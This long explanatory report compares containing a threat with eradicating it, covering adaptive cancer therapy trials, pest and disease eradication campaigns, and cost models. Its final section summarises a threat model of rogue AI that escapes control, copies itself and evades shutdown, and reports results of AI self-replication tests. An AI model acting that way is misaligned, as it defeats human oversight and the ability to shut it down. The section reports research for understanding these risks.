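Before adaptive therapy reached patients, researchers had tried giving everyone treatment breaks by the same rules, with mostly disappointing results. *Intermittent BRAF inhibition in advanced BRAF mutated melanoma* describes an experiment on mice with melanoma in which a cycle of four weeks on the drug vemurafenib and two weeks off controlled tumours throughout seven months of treatment, while tumours treated continuously became resistant after two months. Two randomised trials then tested breaks in patients with melanoma.

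*Addressing Drug Resistance in Cancer* gives the results of two trials that compared continuous treatment with treatment that included breaks. In the trial by Algazi and colleagues, published in 2020, patients went a median of 9.0 months without progression on continuous treatment and 5.5 months with breaks. The difference (p = 0.064) was significant at the threshold of 0.2 that the researchers had set in advance, but not at the usual 0.05. Gonzalez-Cao and colleagues found a larger gap among 70 patients, with 16.2 months on continuous treatment and 6.9 with breaks (p = 0.079). Overall survival did not differ significantly in either trial. According to *Combination of immune-checkpoint inhibitors and targeted therapies for melanoma therapy*, the breaks did not reduce side effects in Algazi's trial.

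A fixed break is the same length however fast a tumour regrows. A fast-growing tumour can progress before the break ends, and treatment of a slow-growing one may resume before its sensitive cells have recovered. The patients who took breaks in Algazi's trial tended to live longer after progression, possibly because some of their tumours were still sensitive to treatment. That would help explain why overall survival was similar in the two groups.

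The prostate cancer trials may have failed for a different reason. In the largest, SWOG 9346, men took hormone treatment continuously for seven months, and only those whose PSA had fallen below 4 ng/ml went on to either continuous or intermittent treatment. Median survival was seven months longer on continuous treatment, but the result was statistically inconclusive. Men on intermittent treatment resumed it when their PSA rose to a set level rather than on a fixed date, but the PSA target for stopping was the same for everyone. Gatenby's group simulated the trial and found that seven months of treatment would have nearly wiped out the sensitive cells, leaving few to compete with the resistant ones. In the Moffitt trial, men were supposed to stop as soon as their PSA had halved.

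The group offered this explanation after the SWOG result was known, and its simulation used a version of the model behind its own trial. The explanation may be right, but it doesn't make a disappointing result evidence for adaptive therapy. The fixed-break trials do count against the simpler idea that giving less drug is enough to delay resistance.

Treatment breaks have had better results in bowel cancer. Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026), in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges*, report that in the IMPROVE trial, breaks during patients' first course of treatment extended survival and reduced side effects, particularly in those with tumours on the left side of the bowel. They also describe the CHRONOS study, in which doctors measured tumour DNA in the blood to find patients whose resistant cells had disappeared during a break and who could then benefit from the same type of drug again. Tumour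 DNA gives more direct evidence than a PSA curve that resistant cells can decline without the drug. It doesn't show that competition from sensitive cells caused the decline, because some resistant cells might decline without the drug even if they had no competitors.

### ANZadapt and ACTOv

ANZadapt is the randomised trial closest to the one Mistry asked for. It began in November 2022, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone*. The Anticancer Fund's *Adaptive therapy in metastatic prostate cancer* describes the plan to assign 168 men with castration-resistant prostate cancer in the Netherlands and Australia to continuous or adaptive treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. The adaptive group follows the Moffitt rule, with monthly PSA tests. The main measure is the time until treatment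 fails, and the researchers also record survival, quality of life and cost.

ANZadapt enrols men before anyone knows whether they will respond, so it avoids the mismatch with the phase 3 patients that Mistry criticised. But men whose PSA never halves will receive the same treatment in either group, which will shrink any difference between the groups. Patients and doctors also know who is in which group, which could influence whether they decide treatment has failed.

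In August 2026, *ANZadapt*, a web page from ANZUP, the cancer trials group that runs the Australian part of the trial, listed the trial as "In Follow-up" and gave no results. The label suggests that ANZUP has finished enrolling its share of the recruitment target, which is 84 men. FindATrial's *Comparing treatment strategies for advanced prostate cancer*, a copy of the international registry entry, still showed all 19 sites as recruiting in June 2026, but it may have been out of date.

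ACTOv compares adaptive with standard carboplatin in women whose ovarian cancer has returned. The Institute of Cancer Research's *Cancer evolution* reported in May 2025 that the trial was recruiting in the UK and aimed to enrol 80 patients over two years. The trial has not yet reported results. Doctors adjust the size of each dose according to CA125, a blood marker of the amount of ovarian cancer, so ACTOv is closer to dose modulation than to the on-off schedule of the prostate trials. Michelle Lockley, who leads the trial, says in the Anticancer Fund's *Adaptive therapy shows promise in fighting drug-resistant cancer* that adaptive therapy would probably work best if doctors based doses on the amount of resistant cancer rather than the total. The resistant cancer is harder to measure, but her group is developing a blood test for it.

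### Results that would support or sink the competition account

Both trials are large enough to detect a benefit as large as the one Moffitt reported, but probably not a modest one. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 40 treatment failures to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a risk reduction as large as Moffitt's for deaths. For a 30 per cent reduction, it needs about 250 failures, which is more than the number of patients in ANZadapt. If ANZadapt finds no significant difference, adaptive therapy could still be slightly better or slightly worse than continuous treatment, but a benefit as large as Moffitt's would be unlikely.

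Even a clear benefit from adaptive therapy would not prove that competition was responsible. If exposure to the drug itself causes cells to become resistant, breaks would delay resistance by reducing that exposure. If competition is responsible, resistant cells should also grow more slowly, or decline, while sensitive cells recover during a pause. Measuring tumour DNA in the blood could test this where the resistance mutations are known. Wu and colleagues list two melanoma trials that use such tests to guide adaptive therapy.

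The competition account would fare worst if treatment failed just as early in the adaptive group and resistant cells grew as fast during pauses as under continuous treatment. Patients might still prefer adaptive therapy if they lived as long on half the drug, but the benefit would not come from competition. Supporters could reply that treatment should stop after a smaller fall in PSA, since the Moffitt simulations gave better results with a 20 per cent fall, but that reply would be weak because the men at Moffitt seemed to gain more than two years of life under the 50 per cent rule, even though many stopped treatment late.

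## When eradication campaigns succeed and when they fail

Eradication depends on reaching every member of a population that can reproduce, and in cancer it is hard to check whether doctors have done this. Success is easier to judge in campaigns against diseases and pests. Governments have tried to remove species from islands, countries and, in a few cases, the whole world, and it is usually obvious within some years whether they succeeded.

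### Six conditions

In the mid-1990s the Australian government scientists Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien, in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, asked whether the country could rid itself of feral goats, rabbits and foxes. In their definition, eradication has to finish by a fixed date, and a campaign without one is really continuing control. Eradication is possible only if three things are true:

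- people remove animals faster than the population replaces them, at every density
- no animals arrive from elsewhere
- every animal that can breed is at risk

It is a better choice than continuing control only if three more are true:

- people can still detect the animals when few remain
- eradication gives better value than control, after discounting (counting future benefits for less than present ones)
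- political and public support is strong enough for the campaign to finish

Keeping removal ahead of breeding gets harder as a campaign succeeds, because the survivors are difficult to find and have more to eat. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, removing the feral goats took 12 years. Goats that survived each cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. As the vegetation recovered, the extra food allowed the goats to double their birth rate, so hunters had to kill twice the proportion each year to keep numbers falling. This resembles competitive release, except that every survivor benefited, not only a resistant type. Finding the last goat took 1,000 days of hunting on an island of 29 square kilometres.

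If some animals inherit a wariness of traps or a tolerance of poison, the campaign never puts them at risk and will fail however long it lasts. Using several methods at once can help, as drug combinations do, because animals that resist one method may be killed by another. On Kapiti Island, also in New Zealand, campaigners removed every possum with a mixture of traps, poison and trained dogs.

Eradication can also cost more than its benefits are worth. In a hypothetical example, Bomford and O'Brien suppose that it costs $16 a hectare each year for ten years and then brings benefits of $8 a hectare each year for ever. If the benefits start only when the last animal is gone, they repay the cost after another twenty years without discounting. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, though, the benefits are worth about $31 a hectare today and the campaign costs about $98, so it never pays for itself.

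Bomford and O'Brien concluded that the techniques of the time were unlikely to remove a widespread pest from a whole continent. They mention 27 "successful" programmes against insects in California, 15 of which removed the same species of fruit fly. But most of their evidence came from shooting, trapping and poisoning, which become less efficient as animals become scarce, while some other methods become more efficient.

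### Smallpox and rinderpest

Eradication campaigns have succeeded against only two infectious diseases worldwide: smallpox and rinderpest, a deadly viral disease of cattle and buffalo. The last naturally acquired case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The last known outbreak of rinderpest was in Kenya in 2001, and the disease was declared eradicated in 2011.

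Smallpox infected only humans, and rinderpest, though it also infected wild animals, apparently could not persist in them once cattle were immune. For each disease, one vaccine protected against every strain, so no resistant type took over even though the viruses kept mutating. Smallpox also gave nearly everyone who caught it a visible rash, so health workers could find the remaining cases and vaccinate the people around each patient, which left the virus with nobody to infect. As outbreaks became rarer, health workers could put more effort into each one, whereas the goat hunters had to spend more and more to find each animal.

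The organisers of the smallpox campaign had also learned from the failure of the malaria programme. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, describe how the smallpox programme gave countries principles to adapt instead of fixed instructions, kept research going, and investigated clusters of cases before single ones, more or less the opposite of what the malaria programme had done.

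### The malaria campaign of 1955 to 1969

The World Health Assembly, which governs WHO, approved the malaria programme in 1955. The programme relied mainly on the insecticide DDT, which workers sprayed on the inside walls of houses once or twice a year to kill mosquitoes that rested there. The parasite needs time to develop inside a mosquito before the insect can pass it on, so killing adult mosquitoes early reduces transmission far more than reducing their numbers. The aim was to interrupt transmission long enough for infections in people to die out. Spraying could then stop, even though mosquitoes remained.

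Mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to DDT by 1951. Supporters of the malaria eradication campaign treated this as a reason to hurry, before the world lost its most promising weapon against the disease. Critics doubted that the plan could work in huge areas without roads or health services. They also warned that people protected from malaria would lose their immunity and be in more danger than before if the protection stopped.

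The malaria eradication campaign did a great deal of good. According to *Global Fight against Malaria*, India's cases fell from 75 million to a few thousand within a few years. *The Global Health System* credits the campaign with considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands, fairly rich countries, or poorer ones with good health services and seasonal malaria. But the campaign as designed could not have eradicated the disease, because it left out sub-Saharan Africa. According to *Malaria eradication in Mexico*, the excluded territories had 90 per cent of the world's cases and deaths.

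Elsewhere, parasites and mosquitoes adapted. Researchers confirmed in 1960 that some malaria parasites resisted the drug chloroquine, and by the mid-1960s they had confirmed that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding contact with DDT, which protects a mosquito as well as resistance does. The campaign also lost funding. The United States, which had supplied more than 85 per cent of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped paying in 1963. In Sri Lanka, which malariologists had regarded as a model, the situation deteriorated for four years while the surveillance system did not respond, and an epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969. The Assembly conceded in 1969 that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon, and it recommended control there as a step towards eradication. Funding shrank further in the 1970s, and severe epidemics broke out in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey.

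Nájera and colleagues attribute these failures more to how WHO and the national programmes ran the campaign than to resistance. Planners assumed they already knew all they needed to, and they dropped older measures such as draining marshes. At first they considered even antimalarial drugs redundant, so in effect they relied on spraying alone. They also had no clear idea of how to find the last cases. When WHO's experts offered rough figures for when to stop spraying, managers treated them as thresholds to pass, whatever the state of local health services. José Nájera, who formerly worked for WHO, was writing with hindsight. Still, a campaign with better surveillance might have noticed Sri Lanka's decline in time, whether or not mosquitoes were resistant.

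### Rats on islands

Eradication has its best record on islands, where the condition that no animals arrive from elsewhere is easiest to meet. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) collected 1,550 attempts up to 2019 to remove invasive vertebrates from islands, 820 of them against rats. The success rate they report leaves out islands that the animals later reinvaded, but the last column of the table counts those as failures.

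| Target | Succeeded | Failed | Reinvaded | Success rate as reported | Success rate counting reinvasions as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 135 | 88% | 72% |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 7 | 73% | 66% |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Goats and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 150 | 13 | 4 | 92% | 90% |

Most reinvasions are by rats, presumably because rats can swim short distances and stow away on boats, while goats need people to bring them. The real success rates may be lower than the reported ones, since people tend not to report failures. Most successful rat eradications were also on tiny islands, with a median area of about ten hectares.

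An eradication campaign can kill almost all of its targets and still fail. In August 2011 helicopters dropped 75 tonnes of poisoned bait on Henderson Island, a remote Pacific island of 43 square kilometres, at a cost of about £1.5 million. Staff saw no rats during the next three months, but a visitor saw one in March 2012, and the population later recovered to between 50,000 and 100,000. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* (Amos, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) compared the rats' DNA before and after the operation and estimated that 60 to 80 had survived. The bait had probably killed about 99.9 per cent of the island's rats.

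The DNA ruled out new arrivals from neighbouring islands. To test for resistance, the researchers caught 58 rats in 2013 and fed 50 of them different doses of the poison. All the rats on the higher doses died, so the survivors' descendants were not resistant. Most likely, a few rats never ate enough bait. *Climate oscillation and the invasion of alien species* cites research that found rat removal fails more often in the tropics and where there are land crabs and coconut palms. Crabs may eat the bait, and rats may prefer coconuts to it.

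Henderson's rats therefore differ from a tumour that has come back after chemotherapy. Rats that survived by luck are as easy to poison as their ancestors, so a second attempt could use the same bait. Island campaigns may not always have that option, because rodent eradication still relies heavily on poison alone, as *The LAST Mile* points out.

Better monitoring can help campaigners find the rats that a single bait drop misses. On Ilha do Meio, a small Brazilian island, researchers put out poison, counted the remaining rats and adjusted the baiting as they went. According to *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population*, the rats were gone within five months. The method cost $3,300 a hectare, several times as much as on Henderson, where dense vegetation and the expense of keeping a ship and helicopters nearby had made monitoring the whole island impractical.

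### The screwworm, removed and returned

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle, wildlife, pets and occasionally people. American scientists found a way to attack it that works better as the fly becomes scarcer. They breed flies in a factory, sterilise them with radiation and release them. A wild female normally mates only once, so if her mate is sterile she leaves no offspring.

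Suppose that a region has a million wild female flies and a million wild males, and that the population would multiply fivefold each generation if left alone. Each generation, a factory releases nine million sterile males, which compete for mates as successfully as wild males do. Only one mating in ten is then fertile, so the next generation has 500,000 females instead of five million. Later generations have about 132,000 females, then 9,500, then 50, then none. But if the region had started with more than 2.25 million wild females, the critical population size for this campaign, the population would have kept growing despite the releases.

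This is why *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* (Mastrangelo and Welch, 2012) lists low density among the method's requirements. On the Caribbean island of Curaçao, which the fly reinfested in 1975, researchers first dropped poisoned bait to cut the adult population by 65 to 85 per cent. They then released 1,575 sterile flies per square kilometre each week, and the remaining wild flies disappeared in three to four weeks. Sterile flies are also useful where screwworms have become resistant to insecticides, as they have in several countries, because a resistant female that mates with a sterile male still has no young. In principle, however, females could evolve to avoid factory-bred males.

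According to *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*, the mainland campaign began in Florida in 1957 and Texas in 1962, moved south through Mexico in the 1980s and reached southern Panama in the late 1990s. It had serious setbacks, including 95,000 cases in the United States in 1972. The last case that originated in the American Southwest during that period was in 1982. The campaign eliminated the fly from the region, but the fly remained in South America and parts of the Caribbean, so work had to continue in Panama to keep it from moving north again.

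That barrier failed. Panama declared an emergency in July 2023 after a surge in cases, and the outbreak spread to Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Honduras and Guatemala within the following year, according to *Of cattle and humans*. CBS News' *Flesh-eating screwworm detected 25 miles from U.S. border, USDA says* reports that Mexico had recorded at least 26,216 cases. Texas had the first U.S. case of the outbreak on 3 June 2026, in a three-week-old calf, according to TCFA's *Summary of New World Screwworm Response* (2026).

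For a while the response seemed to work. The US Department of Agriculture reported four new infestations in August and three in September. Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M, told Texas Public Radio that the summer had been too hot and dry for the fly (*New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*, 2026). Cases climbed quickly when the weather cooled, from 79 to 130 in the first 12 days of November (KEDT, *New World screwworm cases rise to 130*, 2026). By the end of the month the fly was in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona and was approaching California. The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* put November's cases at more than 100, over half of the outbreak's total.

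There are too few sterile flies. Texas Public Radio estimated that plants in Panama and Mexico together make about 200 million a week. That may be too high, because Sözcü's *Büyükbaş hayvanlar için haftada 300 milyon sinek üretecekler* reports that Panama makes about 100 million and a Mexican plant is still working towards the same output. At the density that cleared Curaçao, 200 million flies would cover about 127,000 square kilometres, less than a fifth of Texas. A new Texas plant, due to open in April 2027, should eventually make 300 million a week. Until then, officials have to shift flies between areas, and after USDA moved releases towards Arizona and New Mexico, more cases appeared in South Texas.

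New flies can also keep arriving, because Mexico still had more than 1,500 active cases when USDA was reopening border crossings to Mexican cattle. USDA's animal health agency, APHIS (2026), says it bases the reopenings on animal health risks and an import protocol agreed with Mexico. Some ranchers want the shipments halted again.

Cases in wildlife may also be going undetected. Of the 130 cases in mid-November, 128 were in domestic animals, but people inspect cattle and dogs much more often than deer. But the outbreak is still tiny compared with 1972, and releasing sterile flies has cleared the country before. The United States can probably remove the fly again if it produces enough sterile flies before the population grows much larger. To keep it out, the country would then have to maintain the barrier for as long as the fly survives further south.

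### Refuges work through mating

Bt crops carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make proteins that kill certain caterpillars. Farmers plant a refuge of the ordinary crop alongside them to slow resistance. This resembles adaptive therapy, but the sensitive insects in a refuge restrain resistance in a different way.

*A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* describes resistance to the Bt protein Cry1Ac in the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, as fully recessive. Each insect has two copies of the gene, and only those with two resistant copies survive on Bt cotton. Suppose that one copy in a thousand is resistant, so that one insect in a million has two. If all the cotton is Bt, only these insects survive, and they can mate only with one another, so all their offspring are resistant.

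Suppose that 5 per cent of the cotton is a non-Bt refuge. For every million eggs, about 50,000 insects survive in the refuge and one survives on the Bt cotton. The resistant moth will almost certainly mate with a sensitive one, and their offspring will each have only one resistant copy of the gene, so any that feed on Bt cotton will die. If moths mate at random and resistance does not reduce the insects' fitness, it takes more than fifty generations for half of all copies of the gene to become resistant. With a refuge of 25 per cent, it takes more than 300. Pink bollworms in China have three or four generations a year, so the larger refuge would delay resistance for most of a century.

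Sensitive insects in Bt cotton refuges do not compete with resistant ones for food or space. They slow the spread of resistance only by mating with resistant insects. Tumour cells and most bacteria pass on their resistance intact when they divide, however many sensitive cells surround them. The success of refuges is therefore not evidence that containment through competition works. Both approaches can still benefit if resistance is a disadvantage where the toxin or drug is absent. Insects that resist Bt, for example, may do worse than sensitive ones on ordinary cotton.

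### The pink bollworm, managed and then eradicated

The pink bollworm reached the southwestern United States in 1917. Bt cotton arrived in Arizona in 1996, and regulators required every farm that planted it to also plant a refuge of ordinary cotton. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* reports that most growers complied, and that ordinary cotton made up more than a quarter of the state's crop each year until 2005. The insect remained sensitive to Bt throughout that period. The refuges were probably not the only reason, since resistance also reduced the insect's fitness and gave it incomplete protection.

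The insect became resistant to two Bt proteins in India and to one in Pakistan. In China, resistance rose slightly and then fell back. Chinese farmers have a different kind of refuge, described in *Managing Practical Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bt Cotton in China*, in which the non-Bt plants come from a seed mix. These comparisons between countries are not controlled experiments, but they show that Bt cotton could have lost its effect in Arizona too.

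From 1968, growers' regular releases of sterile moths kept the pink bollworm from establishing itself in California's San Joaquin Valley, according to *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique*. The pest still cost the American cotton industry about $32 million a year, and in 2002 growers began a programme to eradicate it from all the country's cotton areas and from neighbouring parts of northern Mexico. Sources differ on whether Arizona began releasing sterile moths in 2006 or 2007.

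The releases allowed regulators to change the refuge rules drastically. A rare resistant moth would now most likely mate with a sterile one and produce no offspring, which is even better than mating with a sensitive one. The combination of Bt cotton and sterile moths worked, and in 2018 USDA declared the country's cotton areas free of the pest.

Planting refuges before attempting eradication probably helped. Bt cotton kills virtually all sensitive caterpillars, so after ten years of refuges it could still remove nearly the whole population, leaving few survivors for the sterile moths to deal with. If growers had planted only Bt cotton from 1996, they might have faced a resistant population by the time they were ready to eradicate it. Containing a tumour with one drug, by contrast, makes a later cure harder.

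## How a remnant's harm changes the choice

Arizona's cotton growers gave up part of their crop each year to live with the pink bollworm, a loss they could measure and afford, but a patient who lives with a tumour may die of it. The theorems that favour containment include that danger only once the tumour reaches a critical size, and Alvarez and Viossat admit that this assumption helps containment. Hitesh Mistry, the critic of the Moffitt trial, had objected to the assumption in a 2020 preprint subtitled "Beware the Cost of Cumulative Risk".

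### When the risk of death rises with the tumour

Patient data suggest that the danger grows gradually with a tumour's size. *Capillary Network, Cancer and Kleiber Law* (2014) gives a formula for the share of patients who die within a fixed period, 1 − exp(−qrᶻ), where r is the radius of the primary tumour and q and z depend on the type of cancer. If z is 3, the exponent is proportional to the tumour's volume, and so roughly to its number of cells. The formula has no critical size below which patients are safe. But it compares patients whose tumours differ in size, so it doesn't directly show what happens to a patient whose tumour stays the same size for years.

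Suppose that a patient's risk of dying on any day is proportional to the number of tumour cells. The total risk up to a given date then depends on the cumulative burden, which is the tumour's size added up over all the days so far. In the two-type logistic model, dividing the equation for resistant cells by R and integrating gives

cumulative burden = Kt − (K/r) ln(R(t)/R₀)

The number of resistant cells at time t is the only quantity on the right-hand side that treatment can change. The treatment that produces the most resistant cells by a given date therefore carries the least risk up to that date. Alvarez and Viossat proved that this treatment is the maximum tolerated dose. In this model, it gives the patient the best chance of being alive at any date, whatever the growth rate, the carrying capacity or the initial number of resistant cells. This is because sensitive cells slow resistant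 ones only by adding to the burden that kills the patient.

Buhler, Terry and colleagues (2021), in *Do mechanisms matter?*, derived a closely related formula and simulated many treatment schedules. In every model except the one with an Allee effect, fixed breaks and adaptive therapy fell on the same trade-off curve, and a schedule could delay resistant cells only by allowing a higher average burden.

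Once a model includes cumulative risk, whether an adaptive schedule can improve on continuous dosing depends on the law of growth. Mathematical Oncology's *the biomarker conundrum for adaptive dosing* goes too far in claiming that none can. According to Alvarez and Viossat, Mistry's preprint used logistic growth in a tumour that already filled a large share of its capacity. In a Gompertz tumour, even a small burden considerably slows the growth of resistant cells, so containment can prevent a great deal of later growth at little risk.

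The table compares the chance of dying under the two growth laws, assuming a risk of 20 per cent a year at the starting size and no limit on the dose. The logistic tumour is the earlier example that fills half its capacity, with one resistant cell in a thousand and a doubling time of thirty days. The Gompertz tumour is the one Viossat and Noble simulated.

| Tumour | Day | Chance of death by then, containment | Chance of death by then, removal of all sensitive cells |
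|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 329, when removal fails | 16% | 3% |
| Logistic | 598, when containment fails | 28% | 26% |
| Gompertz | 186, when removal fails | 10% | 1% |
| Gompertz | 340, when containment fails | 17% | 53% |

Removal is safer at first in both tumours. Containment never catches up in the logistic tumour, but it overtakes removal after about day 260 in the Gompertz tumour, because by then the resistant cells have grown well past the tumour's original size. Mistry's objection therefore doesn't refute containment, but it does show that a longer time to progression doesn't guarantee a longer life. It also makes the choice of growth law matter even more than when the only question was how long treatment delays failure.

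### What a measure of size leaves out

In the survey by West and colleagues, Joel Brown lists four dangers of keeping a large tumour: the patient may develop symptoms, the blood marker may track the tumour badly, the cancer may go on evolving, and it may spread to new sites. If the cancer goes on evolving, the resistant cells might evolve a way to avoid the fitness disadvantage of resistance. Brown knew of no model of adaptive therapy that included this possibility.

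The first two dangers arose in a trial in metastatic thyroid cancer. One patient responded well and stopped treatment, but began to feel pain before the tumour had regrown to its original size. In another, the marker suggested that the tumour kept growing after treatment resumed. The researchers suspended the trial, although it had not met its formal criteria for stopping. The trial had too few patients to show whether adaptive therapy worked, but the first case shows that a patient may not be able to tolerate even the tumour burden they had at the start.

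The effect of containment on new metastases is unknown. Buhler and colleagues assume that the risk is proportional to the number of cells, in which case a tumour of constant size seeds new ones at a constant rate. Killing sensitive cells quickly would reduce that rate at first, but the resistant cells that replace them may also spread. A new metastasis founded by a resistant cell is also hard to contain, because there are no sensitive cells nearby to hold it back. Melanoma can spread to the brain during continuous or adaptive treatment, even while the treatment is working well elsewhere in the body.

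The benefits of containment also increase with burden, which makes these dangers hard to avoid. In *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty* (2026), adaptive therapy delayed progression longer than continuous treatment in about 95 per cent of simulated cases, and competition was strongest in large tumours. Brown interprets the Moffitt results the same way and suggests resuming treatment as late as possible. Waiting longer increases competition, but it also increases every danger Brown lists.

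### Comparing the costs

A comparison between containment and eradication needs to count the harm a remnant does while it is under control as well as the chance that it escapes. Suppose that an attempt at eradication costs C and succeeds with probability p, and that a failure brings a loss L. The expected cost is

C + (1 − p)L

Containment costs f a year, which includes the harm the remnant does. Each year there is a chance h of a breakout, which also brings the loss L. At a discount rate of d, the expected cost of containment is

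(f + hL)/(d + h)

The numerator is the expected cost of one year. Dividing it by d alone would give the present value of paying that much every year forever. Adding h to d accounts for the payments stopping when a breakout occurs.

As an invented example, let C = 50, p = 0.9, L = 1,000, f = 1 and d = 0.03. Eradication then costs 150. Containment costs about 65 if the yearly chance of a breakout is 0.1 per cent, and 275 if it is 1 per cent. The two strategies cost the same when the yearly chance is about 0.4 per cent, or about one in three over a century.

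Eradication in this example carries a one in ten chance of the same loss immediately, so containment can be the better choice only because its losses come later. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, containment costs 182 even when the yearly chance of a breakout is 0.1 per cent, and eradication is better. Without discounting, containment is always worse, since a breakout is eventually certain. Discounting is easy to defend for a patient of eighty, who may well die of something else first, but much harder to defend when the loss would fall on people not yet born.

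The answer also depends on the yearly chance of a breakout, which is very hard to measure. A threat with a 1 per cent chance each year would have about a 90 per cent chance of staying quiet for ten years. A decade of successful containment therefore doesn't show whether a threat does little harm when contained or is nearly twice as harmful to contain as to eradicate. The chance of a breakout may also rise as the population evolves.

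### Failed attempts, irreversible losses and waiting

The example assumes that a failed eradication is as bad as a breakout, which is often too pessimistic. After eradication failed on Henderson Island, for example, people could try again with the same bait. A failed attempt to cure cancer can be much worse. West and colleagues warn that it may leave too few sensitive cells for adaptive therapy to work, so it may be possible to contain the tumour only before the first treatment. They also cite a model in which a failed attempt at a cure shortened survival.

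The table shows how much this matters, with the other figures unchanged.

| After a failed attempt | Cost at which the strategies are equal | Yearly chance of breakout at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| The full loss occurs | 150 | 0.41% |
| A worse population remains, with a 5% yearly chance of breakout | 114 | 0.27% |
| The same population remains as before | 56 | 0.07% |

Trying to eradicate is worthwhile even when a breakout is very unlikely, provided a failed attempt does no lasting damage. If failure leaves a worse population, containment is the better choice over a wider range of breakout probabilities.

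Whether an irreversible breakout argues for eradication depends on what a failed attempt does. Suppose that the loss from a breakout is ten times as large because nobody can undo it. If a failed attempt brings the same loss, the break-even chance of a breakout falls only from 0.41 to 0.34 per cent a year, because both strategies risk the same disaster. If a failed attempt leaves the population as it was, the break-even chance falls to one in 15,000 a year. A threat that could do permanent damage is therefore worth removing even when a breakout is very unlikely, provided that the attempt can't itself set off the damage.

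Waiting is worth more if knowledge improves in the meantime. Suppose researchers have a 5 per cent chance each year of finding a method of eradication that costs the same but works 99 per cent of the time. At a yearly breakout chance of 1 per cent, the cost of containment then falls from 275 to about 156. The break-even breakout chance rises from 0.41 to 0.94 per cent, so people who contain a threat while looking for a better method can accept more than twice the risk of those who intend to contain it for ever.

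Containing a threat now and eradicating it later only works if the population stays as easy to remove. Suppose a threat has a yearly chance of breaking out of 0.1 per cent for twenty years and 1 per cent after that. Containing it indefinitely costs about 178, more than eradicating it at once. Containing it for twenty years and then eradicating it on the original terms costs about 111. But this plan fails if resistance has made the eradication method useless by then.

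### Pests that spread

Economists who study invasive species compare eradication and containment with a third option, slowing the spread. The choice depends largely on the size of the infested area, because the cost of eradication grows with the area, while the cost of a barrier grows only with the length of its edge.

Suppose that a pest occupies a circle of land and does $1,000 of damage per square kilometre each year. Eradicating it costs $50,000 per square kilometre, and a barrier that stops it from spreading costs $20,000 per kilometre each year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent and a radius of 10 kilometres, eradication costs $16 million, while containing the pest for ever costs $52 million, including the damage inside the circle. At a radius of 100 kilometres, eradication costs $1.57 billion and containment $1.47 billion. The two cost the same at a radius of 80 kilometres. Once the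 pest occupies nearly all the land where it can live, a barrier protects little, and tolerating the pest may be cheapest.

This is why delay is so harmful to eradication. *Effective resource allocation to combat invasions of the spotted lanternfly (Lycorma delicatula)* (2025), which models control of an insect that feeds on vines and trees, notes that hesitation over budgets or urgency harms efforts to eradicate invaders. It adds that slowing the spread could still limit the economic damage. But slowing a pest takes as much careful planning as removing it, because in the paper's model, spreading control measures at random across the insect's life stages can be inefficient and even disastrous.

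Geography can make a barrier much cheaper than a full circle would be. The screwworm barrier in Panama, for example, had to cross only a narrow strip of land to protect a continent.

The calculation also changes when an invader crosses borders, the subject of *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management* (2026). A country with few cattle might reasonably tolerate screwworms because they would do it little harm, while its neighbour paid every year to keep them out. Eradicating the flies might be cheapest for the two countries together, even though neither would pay for it alone. The paper's model also includes an Allee effect, which can make eradication cheaper because a campaign doesn't have to find the last survivors.

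## What evolutionary biologists and their critics say about removing rogue AI

No one has yet reported a self-sustaining rogue AI population, so the debate about removing one rests on tests of separate abilities and on comparisons with organisms. In November 2024, METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. The paper describes an AI system that gets out of human control, obtains money and computing power, runs more copies of itself and evades attempts to shut them down.

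### What the replication tests have measured

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides this problem into parts. An AI system would have to obtain resources and a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), copy the weights to another computer and keep the copy running there.

The best model in the 2025 tests was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 15 of the 20 families of tasks, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With the hardest versions of the tasks, it met that standard in nine families. The standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts would meet it. Models were good at dealing with cloud computing companies, but they failed completely at the identity checks that financial firms require, and they struggled to set up copies that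 would last. Even a model that passed every task might fail to combine them.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked a simplified version of these skills over time. By December 2025, two models had reached a 60 per cent success rate, according to Hyperight, a technology site. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the institute had found no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour of this kind.

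In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, reported that models succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts at replication, up from about 6 per cent a year earlier. Live in the Future points out that the conditions helped a lot, since the researchers chose computers that were easy to break into and told the models to replicate. Models whose developers keep the weights private installed a different model instead of copying themselves.

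*SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, scores the ability to make a working copy separately from the ability to persist in different computing environments. Persistence is probably more important for choosing a strategy, because a copy that stops running when its server bill comes due does not need an eradication campaign.

### When copying becomes evolution

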